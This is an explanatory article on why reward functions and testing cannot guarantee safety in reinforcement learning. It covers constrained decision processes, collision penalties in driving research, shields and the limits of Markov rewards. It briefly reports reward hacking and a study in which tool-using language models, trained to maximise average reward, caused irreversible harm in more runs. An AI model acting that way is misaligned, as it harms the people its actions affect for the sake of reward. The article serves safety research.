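# Why a reward function cannot by itself guarantee a safe reinforcement learning agent, and what testing can show

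## What does a reinforcement learning agent optimise, and what would a safety guarantee say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that has brought higher total reward, without being told which action is right. Engineers have used the method to play Go and video games, to control robots and drones, and to fine-tune language models.

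A high score does not show whether a reinforcement learning agent working near people will avoid situations that must not occur, such as a collision. To settle that, we need to know exactly what training maximises and what a safety guarantee would state.

### The objective

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with partly random outcomes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it with six parts. The first two are a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and battery charge), and a set of actions. The third is a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state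 and action, not on how the agent got there. An initial distribution gives the probability of each starting state, and a reward function assigns a number, possibly negative, to each step. The last part is a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may be deterministic, with one action per state, or it may assign probabilities to several. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its many parameters. The transition probabilities are normally unknown to the agent at first, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

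One run through the environment yields a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return of the run is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1 all rewards weigh the same. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The return differs from run to run, because the starting state, the policy's own choices and the environment's responses can all involve chance. What the agent tries to maximise is therefore the expected return of its policy π, the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability:

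J(π) = E[G]

There is a second way to write the same quantity. Each reward in a run belongs to some state s and some action a that the agent took there, so one can regroup the sum by these pairs. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Hence

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the visit count, the number of times per run that the policy takes that action in that state, on average. (If γ is below 1, later visits count for less here too.) The two formulas always agree, but the second makes a limitation easier to see. J depends on a policy only through its visit counts. A disaster enters the sum in the same way as a wasted second, as a number multiplied by a frequency, and if the frequency is tiny then so is the contribution, unless the designer has made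 the number very large.

Training does not have access to J, so it uses an estimate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual one, which is the average result of running the policy N times. Many popular algorithms then alter this estimate to make it steadier, which usually adds some systematic error.

### A cart beside a ledge

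For example, a delivery cart in a warehouse might have four states: depot, floor, ledge and fallen. At the depot, the cart chooses between two routes. The floor route always ends in a delivery and earns 9. The ledge route is shorter, and a delivery by that route earns 10, but with probability 0.001 the cart falls and receives a reward of −C instead, where C is a positive number that the designer must choose. A run ends with a delivery or a fall, and rewards are not discounted.

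The cart has a choice only at the depot, so a policy here is just the probability of taking the ledge route. A visit count of 0.5 for that choice means the cart takes the ledge route in half of its runs.

### What counts as a violation

The obvious safety requirement is that the cart never falls. This is a safety property, a statement that the system never enters any of a list of bad states. A violation is a run that breaks it. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) uses the same convention, counting a violation whenever the agent enters an unsafe state.

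*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) takes its definition of safety from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications. A specification is a safety specification if every sequence of events that breaks it has already broken it at some finite point, after which no continuation can repair the breach. Two examples are "the water tank never holds less than one litre" and "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The valve rule requires remembering when the valve opened, but one can add a timer to the description of the state, so that closing too early becomes a bad state like any other. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, because no finite stretch of flight proves that the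 drone will never arrive.

The cart's safety property does not include the 9, the 10 or C, so whether a run breaks the property does not depend on the run's reward.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proved statement about violations. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) notes that such guarantees ultimately derive only from the assumptions and structure in the formal description of the problem. The review ranks safety requirements in three levels.

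A guarantee of **no violation ever** means that the probability of the agent entering a bad state is zero. In the cart example, a policy that always takes the floor route meets this standard, but one with any chance of taking the ledge route does not. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) obtain such guarantees by treating the environment as an opponent, so that unlikely events count as much as likely ones. They concede that this standard is often too strict. A delivery drone, for example, may be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies very erratically.

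**Violation probability below a bound.** The agent may enter a bad state, but with a probability of at most δ:

P(the run contains a bad state) ≤ δ

A cart that always takes the ledge route satisfies this condition for δ = 0.001 but not for δ = 0.0001. The guarantee also depends on the period the probability covers. Brunke and colleagues write the condition for each time step, whereas Mestres and colleagues write it for the whole run, and the difference can be large. If an agent is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, and failures at different steps are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a violation only about 37 per cent of the time. A bound over unlimited time is hard to obtain for the same reason. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a small probability at every moment will eventually happen, so they usually fix a horizon, such as the length of a mission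 or the life of a battery.

**Average cost below a bound.** The designer defines a cost c, separate from the reward, and requires that its expected total stay below a limit d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

A decision problem with a reward to maximise and a limit of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. It lists this formulation among the most popular, largely because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and the same algorithms can handle it. Brunke and colleagues put it in their lowest level, where the system only "encourages" safe behaviour.

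The low ranking is justified because we can infer little about any single run from a limit on the average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the constraint it uses to define safety does not ensure that every run stays within the limit. The paper's main theorem holds "with probability at least 1 − 2δ". This is the probability that all the policies selected by the learning procedure respect the limit on average, not a bound on accidents.

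A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much individual runs can differ from their average. Each move to the left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both. If damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy moves left exactly five times and then right, so every run does 5 units of damage. If the limit applies only to average damage, the optimal policy in the paper moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is also 5 units, but one run in six does no damage and about 13 per cent of runs do more than 10 units.

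The two weaker guarantees are related. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step the agent spends in a bad state and 0 otherwise. Wachi and colleagues give a short proof that the probability of a violation is then at most the expected total cost. The probability of being in a bad state at some step is no larger than the sum of the probabilities for each step, and that sum is the average number of bad steps. So an average-cost limit of 0.001 implies a violation probability of at most 0.001, provided the cost is not discounted. But a low violation probability does not imply a low average cost. If one run in a thousand contains 500 bad steps and the others contain none, the violation probability is 0.001 and the average cost is 0.5. Mestres and colleagues observe more generally that a suitable cost can enforce a probability bound, but that the two requirements are not equivalent. They coincide for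 the cart because it can fall only once per run.

### The argument for constraints from outside

With these terms in place, the case for enforcing safety from outside the agent runs as follows.

1. The objective is an average. A policy can have a high J although some of its runs contain violations.
2. The reward may be wrong. If it differs from what the designer wants, an agent can gain reward while doing worse by the designer's own standard, a failure known as reward hacking.
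3. Training and tests reach only some situations. In use, the agent will meet states that it has not met before.
4. Rare failures escape tests. A feasible number of trial runs will often contain no instance of a failure that is rare enough, so a clean record does not prove that the failure cannot happen.
5. Therefore, where violations are unacceptable, the constraints must come from outside the agent.

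Premises 1 and 2 concern what even a perfectly trained agent would do, while premises 3 and 4 concern what anyone can know about the agent they actually have. Together, the four premises do not quite establish the conclusion. They imply that a high score and a good test record do not guarantee safety, but someone could accept that and still hope to prove the finished policy safe by analysing the network directly. The conclusion also requires the assumption that an outside component can do better, which needs its own defence.

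The argument developed in research on shields, components outside the agent that block or replace actions that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues began their 2017 paper by observing that reinforcement learning finds policies that maximise reward but do not necessarily guarantee safety, either while the agent learns or afterwards. Drawing on earlier work, they added that an agent can explore without ever entering an undesirable state only if it has outside knowledge. This second claim is most convincing for the learning phase. An agent that knows nothing about ledges can learn about them only by going over one, whereas a fully trained agent may have learned to avoid them.

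In November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues restated the case in *Communications of the ACM* and extended it to the period after learning. They write that even an agent acting on the best of what it knows is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. The premise about testing appears in an earlier survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022). They say that testing, like the usual methods for making AI systems more robust, can often reveal only the presence of failures, not their absence. They also argue that nobody can verify a learner in advance because its behaviour is not yet known. That is true while the agent is still learning, but it does not by itself rule out checking a policy after training.

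Papers differ in how strongly they state the first premise. According to the abstract of *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning*, reward-maximising policies "generally do not adhere to safety". This is a claim about how such policies usually behave, so it would need evidence from many tasks. The argument needs only the weaker claim made by Alshiekh and colleagues, that maximising reward does not guarantee safety, which a single counterexample is enough to establish. Mestres and colleagues start from the same weaker claim, although they build safety into the training procedure instead of using a shield.

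### Three families of methods

Könighofer and colleagues sort approaches to safe reinforcement learning into three families. The first shapes the reward, for instance by subtracting points for dangerous actions. In the cart example, this means choosing C. The second adds a cost with its own limit, which gives a constrained Markov decision process. The third blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs, as a shield does.

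Their article credits the third family with formal safety guarantees, either absolute or probabilistic, and stresses that these are always relative to the model of the world behind the shield. Wachi and colleagues list several algorithms from the other families that also come with a proof, in this case that the average cost stays within its limit, sometimes during training as well as after it. Mestres and colleagues also cover limits on the probability of a violation. They prove that, with high probability, any overshoot of the limit during training stays below a bound, provided the first policy is safe. The bound is the systematic error in the estimates plus a term that shrinks as the number of runs grows. This guarantee is of the second or third strength, never the first, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with a humanoid robot and a small drone did not meet all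 of its assumptions.

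## Can the policy with the highest expected reward be unsafe?

Suppose the agent receives exactly the reward its designer wrote, and training finds the policy with the highest expected return, J. That policy can still be unsafe, as a short calculation for the delivery cart shows.

The floor route is worth 9. With a fall, and a reward of −C, in one run out of 1,000, the ledge route is worth

J(ledge) = 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × C = 9.99 − 0.001C,

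which beats 9 whenever C is below 990. A designer who sets C at 900 has made a fall cost as much as 90 deliveries, which may look strict. Yet the ledge route then scores 9.09, so the optimal cart takes it every time and falls about ten times in 10,000 runs. More training would not change this, since no policy scores higher.

As the penalty C rises past 990, the best policy switches abruptly from always taking the ledge to never taking it. A cart that mixes the two routes scores a weighted average of 9 and J(ledge), so it can never score higher than the better of the two. The threshold depends on how dangerous the ledge is. If the cart falls with probability q, the ledge route has the higher expected reward whenever C is less than 1/q − 10. With q = 0.0001, the designer needs a penalty above 9,990 instead of 990. Rarer accidents require larger penalties, so the designer must already know roughly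 how rare the accident is to choose a large enough penalty.

If expected reward is the right standard and a penalty of 900 correctly reflects how bad a fall is, the ledge is the better choice. Compared with taking the floor, the cart gains one point on 999 of 1,000 ledge runs and loses 909 on the other, for a net gain of 90. But the safety property requires that the cart never fall, however many points it would gain by taking the risk. A designer who wants that property and also sets C = 900 has asked for two different things, and the optimal policy only maximizes the expected reward.

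### What a high score does imply

J does carry some information about safety. Let p be the probability of a violation. Suppose that no run earns more than R and that every violating run earns −C. The runs without a violation then contribute at most (1 − p)R to the average, and the others contribute −pC, so

J ≤ (1 − p)R − pC = R − p(R + C).

Rearranging gives a bound on the violation probability:

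p ≤ (R − J) / (R + C).

The numerator is the shortfall from a perfect score. Each violation adds at least R + C to that shortfall, so a small shortfall means few violations.

For the cart, R is 10. With C = 900, the ledge policy scores 9.09 and its bound is 0.91/910 = 0.001, which is exactly its accident rate. The floor policy scores 9, so its bound is 1/910, or about 0.0011. The floor policy's bound is slightly worse even though the policy is harmless, because it loses a point by taking a longer route, and someone who knows only the score can't rule out that it lost the point to falls. So we cannot tell from the scores which policy is safe, even if we know them exactly, and estimating them from tests adds further error. The bound is also zero only if J equals R, which requires a perfect run every time.

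The bound is more useful when a safe policy with a decent score exists. The floor policy guarantees that the best score is at least 9, so the optimal policy's violation probability is at most 1/(10 + C). At C = 990, where the ledge stops being optimal, the bound is 0.001. At C = 1,000,000, it is about one in a million. This is an argument for very large penalties, but published reward functions have often used small ones.

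### Penalties in published driving research

The best-known audit is by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of these closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. For each reward function, they estimated the return in three cases: the car completes its trip, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked.

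One of the ten had to drop out, because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. Of the other nine reward functions, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. These are five of the nine:

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 0.00002 for total damage, 2 for leaving the lane | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
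| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a motion planner (2020) | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Turn at an intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives one point per metre, so half a kilometre of progress earns far more than a crash loses. In the motion-planner reward, the parked car does badly mainly because it loses points every second for not driving at the desired speed. An agent trained on these rewards would not necessarily seek out crashes, because a crash ends the run and forfeits the reward for the rest of the trip, so completing the trip safely still scores highest. But if the only choices were to stay put or to drive off towards a certain collision, the collision would score higher under seven of the nine rewards.

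Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk the other two rewards would accept. Their method uses **indifference points**, an idea from utility theory. Take a gamble that ends in success with probability p and in a crash otherwise, and find the p at which its average return equals the return of not gambling:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked).

For the intersection reward, driving and parking have equal expected reward when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p ≈ 0.835. Driving therefore beats parking even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. The turn is about 20 metres long, so that is one collision per 0.11 km. For the stricter of the two rewards, the figure is one collision per 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of American drivers aged 16 to 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards,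 driving would beat parking at up to about 2,000 times that rate.

The same method works for the cart, with the floor route as the safe alternative. At C = 900, the indifference point is one fall in 910 ledge runs. The bound for the floor policy gave the same figure because both come from the same equation. The real rate is one fall in 1,000 runs, so the ledge route has the higher expected reward.

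The exact driving figures depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues often had to assume a route length of 1 km, and they summed rewards without discounting, although nearly all of the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would probably not fix the rewards that give a car points as it drives, because a crash comes at the end and its penalty would shrink more than the earlier gains. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, which should not be held to the standards of real roads.

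The bigger caveat is that these were research projects in simulators, and their rewards had to get learning started. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had set their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. The audit is good evidence about research habits up to 2020, but weak evidence about what a company would put on the road.

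Later reviews suggest some change since then. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes collision penalties that designers still set by hand, though some grow with speed or damage. It criticizes these rewards for scoring a near miss the same as a comfortably safe drive. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists several reward terms that address near misses, such as a penalty for an imminent collision.

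Papers vary widely in how heavily they penalise collisions. In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a collision takes off 200 points, as much as the car earns in about 25 time steps at its target speed. The reward also takes off 200 when the time to a collision ahead is too short, and includes a small constant penalty to stop the car from standing still. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes off 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked earns nothing, driving breaks even when the car arrives on 15/40, or 37.5 per cent, of its trips and hits a pedestrian on the rest. A car that hit a pedestrian on 60 per cent of its trips would therefore still outscore one that never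 left. This calculation ignores the rewards for speed and progress and any safety constraint outside the reward.

Language models that act through software tools can face the same dilemma as the cart. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,295 tasks in which a user makes a harmless request, but acting on it at once occasionally causes irreversible damage. The hazard was present in 12.4 per cent of runs on average. A model could check first and give up a little reward, much as the cart can take the floor. Runs that went straight ahead earned more on average than runs that checked. The researchers then trained three models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method that maximises average reward. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-8B, caused harm in 91.6 per cent of the runs that contained a hazard. Afterwards it did so in 99.7 per cent, while completing more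 of its tasks. On a second set of tasks, adapted from another benchmark, harm rose from 31.2 to 86.3 per cent. These results show that the effect can occur outside a toy example, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training, because the tasks were designed around rare hazards.

### The case for a very large penalty

If C = 900 is too small, there is good theoretical support for choosing a much larger penalty, such as a billion. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers systems with no randomness in which failure, once unavoidable, arrives within some fixed time. It proves that these systems always have a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can be avoided. Such a policy also collects as much reward as any safe policy could, and this remains true if the penalty is raised further. This is because, without randomness, an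 agent that can avoid failure never incurs the penalty, however large it is.

The required penalty depends on the rest of the reward. In one example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of range. Any penalty above zero was enough when the agent received a reward of 1 only for reaching the target state, but the penalty had to be about 111 when it received 1 for being at roughly the right height, regardless of speed.

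Delay matters too, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives an explicit condition for a setting in which the agent receives −C at every step after it fails:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the failure it leads to. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a C of 0.11 is enough when H is 10, but C must exceed 151 when H is 500.

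The cart's world is random, so these two results do not cover it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for chance. It defines a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, even if that probability is still above zero. Its penalty is the range of ordinary rewards multiplied by the longest expected length of a run, then divided by "controllability", which is roughly the smallest difference in risk between any two policies. The penalty therefore has to be large when policies differ little in risk.

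If the cart's choice of route counts as a single step, the range of rewards is 1, the run length is 1 and the controllability is 0.001, so the formula gives 1,000. This is slightly higher than necessary, since any value above 990 works for the cart, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the formula's result as the exact threshold.

Experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues also support using penalties. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the run, an agent that estimated its own penalty while learning failed far less often than agents trained with a separate limit on cost. It also collected less reward, and the researchers describe its policies as very risk-averse.

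### The case against it

A heavily penalised agent can learn to do nothing during training. While it still crashes often, standing still earns it the most reward, but it then gathers no experience from which to improve. An optimal cart would not stand still, because the floor route is harmless and earns a reward of 9. Knox and colleagues considered this common objection to their audit and thought designers could get around it by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

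Experiments with language models suggest that the effect of penalties depends on what else the reward includes. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that training on penalties alone reduced task success to zero in every repetition, but that penalties worked well when they also rewarded the outcome. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained with both took 0.66 destructive actions per run, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on the outcome alone. The model trained with both also issued about three times as many productive commands, though each model solved roughly a tenth of the tasks.

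*RLNVR* (2025) reports a less successful case, in which several penalties on the same text added up to more than the positive rewards and the language model began echoing its prompt. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent, and the paper recommends that they never total more than half of the typical reward. For the cart, this rule would limit C to about 5, but safety requires 990. The rule may suit frequent, minor faults in writing, but it would not work for rare disasters.

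A different problem arises when neither route is free of risk. Suppose the floor route also had an accident with probability one in a million, and the cart could stay at the depot for a reward of 0. If C were above roughly 9 million, the best policy would be to never deliver anything. With an infinite penalty, any policy that could lead to an accident has a J of minus infinity, whether the chance is one in a million or one in two. If staying at the depot also carries a small risk, every policy has the same J, so J can't be used to rank them.

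People do not treat small risks this way. Knox and colleagues point out that government agencies routinely put a finite price on reducing the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to distort behaviour when failure is always possible, and suggest setting an explicit limit on risk in such cases.

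A penalty alone also cannot reliably produce a chosen level of risk. Suppose the warehouse accepts at most five falls in 10,000 runs. The best policy within that limit takes the ledge on half of its runs. No value of C makes this policy the only optimal one, because below 990 the cart always takes the ledge and above 990 it never does. At exactly 990, every mixture of the two routes scores 9, so an optimal learner might choose any of them. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone suit tasks where the permitted risk is zero.

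Learning from rare, huge penalties is also hard in practice. About 90 per cent of batches of 100 ledge runs contain no fall. The average return in those batches is 10 whether C is 900 or a million, so the learner gets no warning from them. With C at a million, a single fall lowers a batch's average to about −9,990. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that theory favours the highest possible penalty, but that one set too high may cause numerical instability when the agent approximates its estimates of future reward, as neural networks do. Massiani and colleagues add that their proof does not hold for neural networks, because changing the estimate for a dangerous state can also change the estimates for safe ones. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

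Some training methods largely cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each result and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one run in a group of eight ends in disaster and the other seven earn the same reward, the bad run gets a score of −√7, about −2.6, whatever the penalty. Dong and colleagues tested this by multiplying all negative rewards by 4 and by 8. For Qwen3-8B, harm fell from 99.7 per cent to 98.6 per cent with the first multiplier and 94.3 per cent with the second, still above the untrained model's 91.6 per cent. The defect is in the training method rather than in J, since an agent that maximised J would respond to a larger penalty. Dong and colleagues' remedy is a risk-sensitive objective that gives extra weight to the worst runs.

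A larger penalty may also fail to create a margin for error. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes policies that had to reach a goal without hitting pillars. Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10 did not reproduce the clearance that the researchers obtained with a reward based on position relative to the obstacles. A policy that passes a millimetre from a pillar without touching it incurs no penalty, so multiplying the penalty by 50 adds no incentive to keep further away. The researchers tested only these two increases and could not rule out that a still larger penalty would work, although it might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

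## Can a safety requirement be written into the reward or the training constraints?

So far, the cart's designer could choose only the penalty C. A more elaborate reward function might produce exactly the behaviour that a safety requirement describes. Many researchers have assumed that a suitable reward exists for any goal.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as learning and perception, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their proposal concerns the abilities an agent would develop,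 and it could be true even if some safety requirements had no matching reward.

But Silver and colleagues also claimed that a single numerical reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. They regarded methods that use several rewards, or that model risk explicitly, as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disagreed, arguing partly on safety grounds that important aspects of intelligence need more than one reward. Their arguments are mostly qualitative. Which goals a reward can express is a mathematical question, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the most complete answer in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

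They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They prove that some reward reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions, and they have written the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The ranking must compare every pair of gambles, though it may rate them equal, and it must contain no cycles. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers the mixture containing A when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good as B.

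These four conditions guarantee that a reward exists, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition lets the reward depend only on the latest step, as R(s, a) does, which makes it a Markov reward. It requires that adding the same first step to two histories scales the difference in value between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

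Two natural safety requirements break these conditions. The first, putting safety strictly first, breaks continuity. Suppose a delivery by the ledge is worth 10, a delivery by the floor is worth 9, and a fall is worth −C. Continuity requires some small chance of falling at which the designer finds the ledge route exactly as good as a certain delivery by the floor. With C = 900, that chance is one in 910. If the designer would refuse the ledge route however small the chance of falling, no finite C matches the designer's ranking.

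A designer who accepts a limited amount of risk breaks independence. Suppose the cart should collect as much reward as it can while staying within the earlier limit of five falls in 10,000 runs on average. The ledge route alone exceeds the limit, so the designer prefers the floor. Now suppose each option is mixed half and half with the floor. The first mixture averages five falls in 10,000 runs, which is just allowed, and it earns more than the second, which is still just the floor, so the designer's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal with four histories and two rewards, and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their account of a goal.

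This could be taken as a criticism of the limit rather than the reward. A designer who approves of tossing a coin to choose between the routes will want to switch to the floor if the coin comes up "ledge", because the ledge alone exceeds the limit. That looks irrational for a single decision. Tossing a coin is easier to defend for a warehouse that makes thousands of runs a year under a rule about its average number of falls, because the coin only spreads a permitted risk over the runs.

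### A rule that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had earlier found failures that don't involve attitudes to risk. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories, and showed that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, the agent must take different actions in two states.

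Suppose a controller in a chemical plant comes to two valves in turn and must open exactly one of them. Let a and b be the rewards for opening the first valve and for leaving it shut, and let c and d be the corresponding rewards for the second. We ignore discounting because it would not affect the argument.

1. Opening only the first valve must score more than opening both, so a + d > a + c, and therefore d > c.
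2. Opening only the second valve must score more than opening neither, so b + c > b + d, and therefore c > d.

No numbers satisfy both, because the right choice at the second valve depends on what happened at the first, which the state does not record. If the designer adds "first valve open" to the state, the reward at the second valve can differ between the two cases and the contradiction disappears. Bowling and colleagues note that enlarging the state also resolves Abel and colleagues' original example. This remedy is practical for many safety rules, provided the designer knows what the agent has to remember.

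Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The valve problem is therefore not an isolated case, although a random set of policies is unlikely to resemble anything a designer would ask for.

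A reward can make some cautious behaviour optimal. In a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square, the agent slips sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. Abel and colleagues chose two careful policies, which never move towards the fire from a neighbouring square and rely on slips to get past it. Their algorithm found a reward that made exactly these two policies optimal. Under the usual reward, plus 1 for the goal and minus 1 for the fire, different policies were optimal.

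The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and it reports when no suitable reward exists. But Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose a reward that will work there.

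Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find the same difficulty with requirements about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". This rule doesn't require the agent to go back, so a reward for going back would be wrong. For any known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them, but the list would differ in another environment. Skalse and Abate suggest that such rules could be useful for safety. For example, an agent trained in an imperfect simulator might be safer if it avoided every state from which it could quickly reach danger, and not just the danger.

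### Is it enough to get the best policy right?

These theorems are consistent with the result of Massiani and colleagues in the previous section, that in systems without randomness some finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure. That result concerns only optimal policies, whereas Bowling and colleagues require the reward to rank all policies correctly.

Skalse and Abate concede that the question is almost trivial if all that matters is which policy is optimal. If a policy picks one fixed action in each state, a designer can make it optimal by giving a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other. But the designer must then already know the right action in every state, which leaves little for the agent to learn.

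They prefer to compare complete rankings because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The cart example shows why this matters for safety. Suppose the cart can also stay at the depot for a reward of 0, and C is 1,000, which is large enough to make the floor route optimal. A strict safety-first rule ranks staying put above any policy that could lead to a fall. But a policy that takes the ledge once in a million runs and the floor otherwise scores almost exactly 9, compared with 0 for staying put. C would have to exceed nine billion to reverse this order, and even more for a policy that used the ledge more rarely.

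A large penalty can be enough to enforce the requirement "no violation ever" if training reaches the optimum. But if training stops short, a slightly unsafe policy may earn more reward than a perfectly safe one that achieves less.

### Aversion to risk

Average return counts every point equally, regardless of how much the results vary. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a guaranteed 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so an agent that maximizes average return takes it. Economists usually describe a preference for the guaranteed 5 with a utility function, such as a logarithm, in which each extra point counts for less than the last.

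Skalse and Abate prove that risk aversion cannot in general be built into the reward, contrary to what Silver and colleagues' claim about it suggests. If two rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order, the return under one must equal the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant, so it cannot be the other's logarithm, square or exponential. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which almost every application meets.

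The reason is that how much risk an agent should take next may depend on the reward it has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account unless the state includes it. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus k times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time, which scores better when k exceeds 2. The agent can follow this policy only if its state includes the first reward. Bowling and colleagues' solution is again to enlarge the state.

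The theorem also has an exception that covers the cart. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer can transform the return in any way if no two histories in the environment lead to the same situation. The cart makes only one decision per run, so its designer can express any degree of caution about a fall by raising C.

Another approach changes what training maximises. A common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over the worst share α of runs. Written as a formula, it is

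CVaR_α(π) = max over v of { v − E[max(v − G, 0)] / α },

where G is the return of a run. The v that gives the maximum is the cut-off between the worst share α and the rest. With α = 1, CVaR is simply the average over all runs.

On the ledge route, the cart falls once in 1,000 runs, so at α = 0.01 falls make up a tenth of the worst 1 per cent of runs. With C = 900, the CVaR is 0.1 × (−900) + 0.9 × 10 = −81. The floor route has a CVaR of 9, so a cart trained on this objective would avoid the ledge, whereas a cart trained on the plain average would take it.

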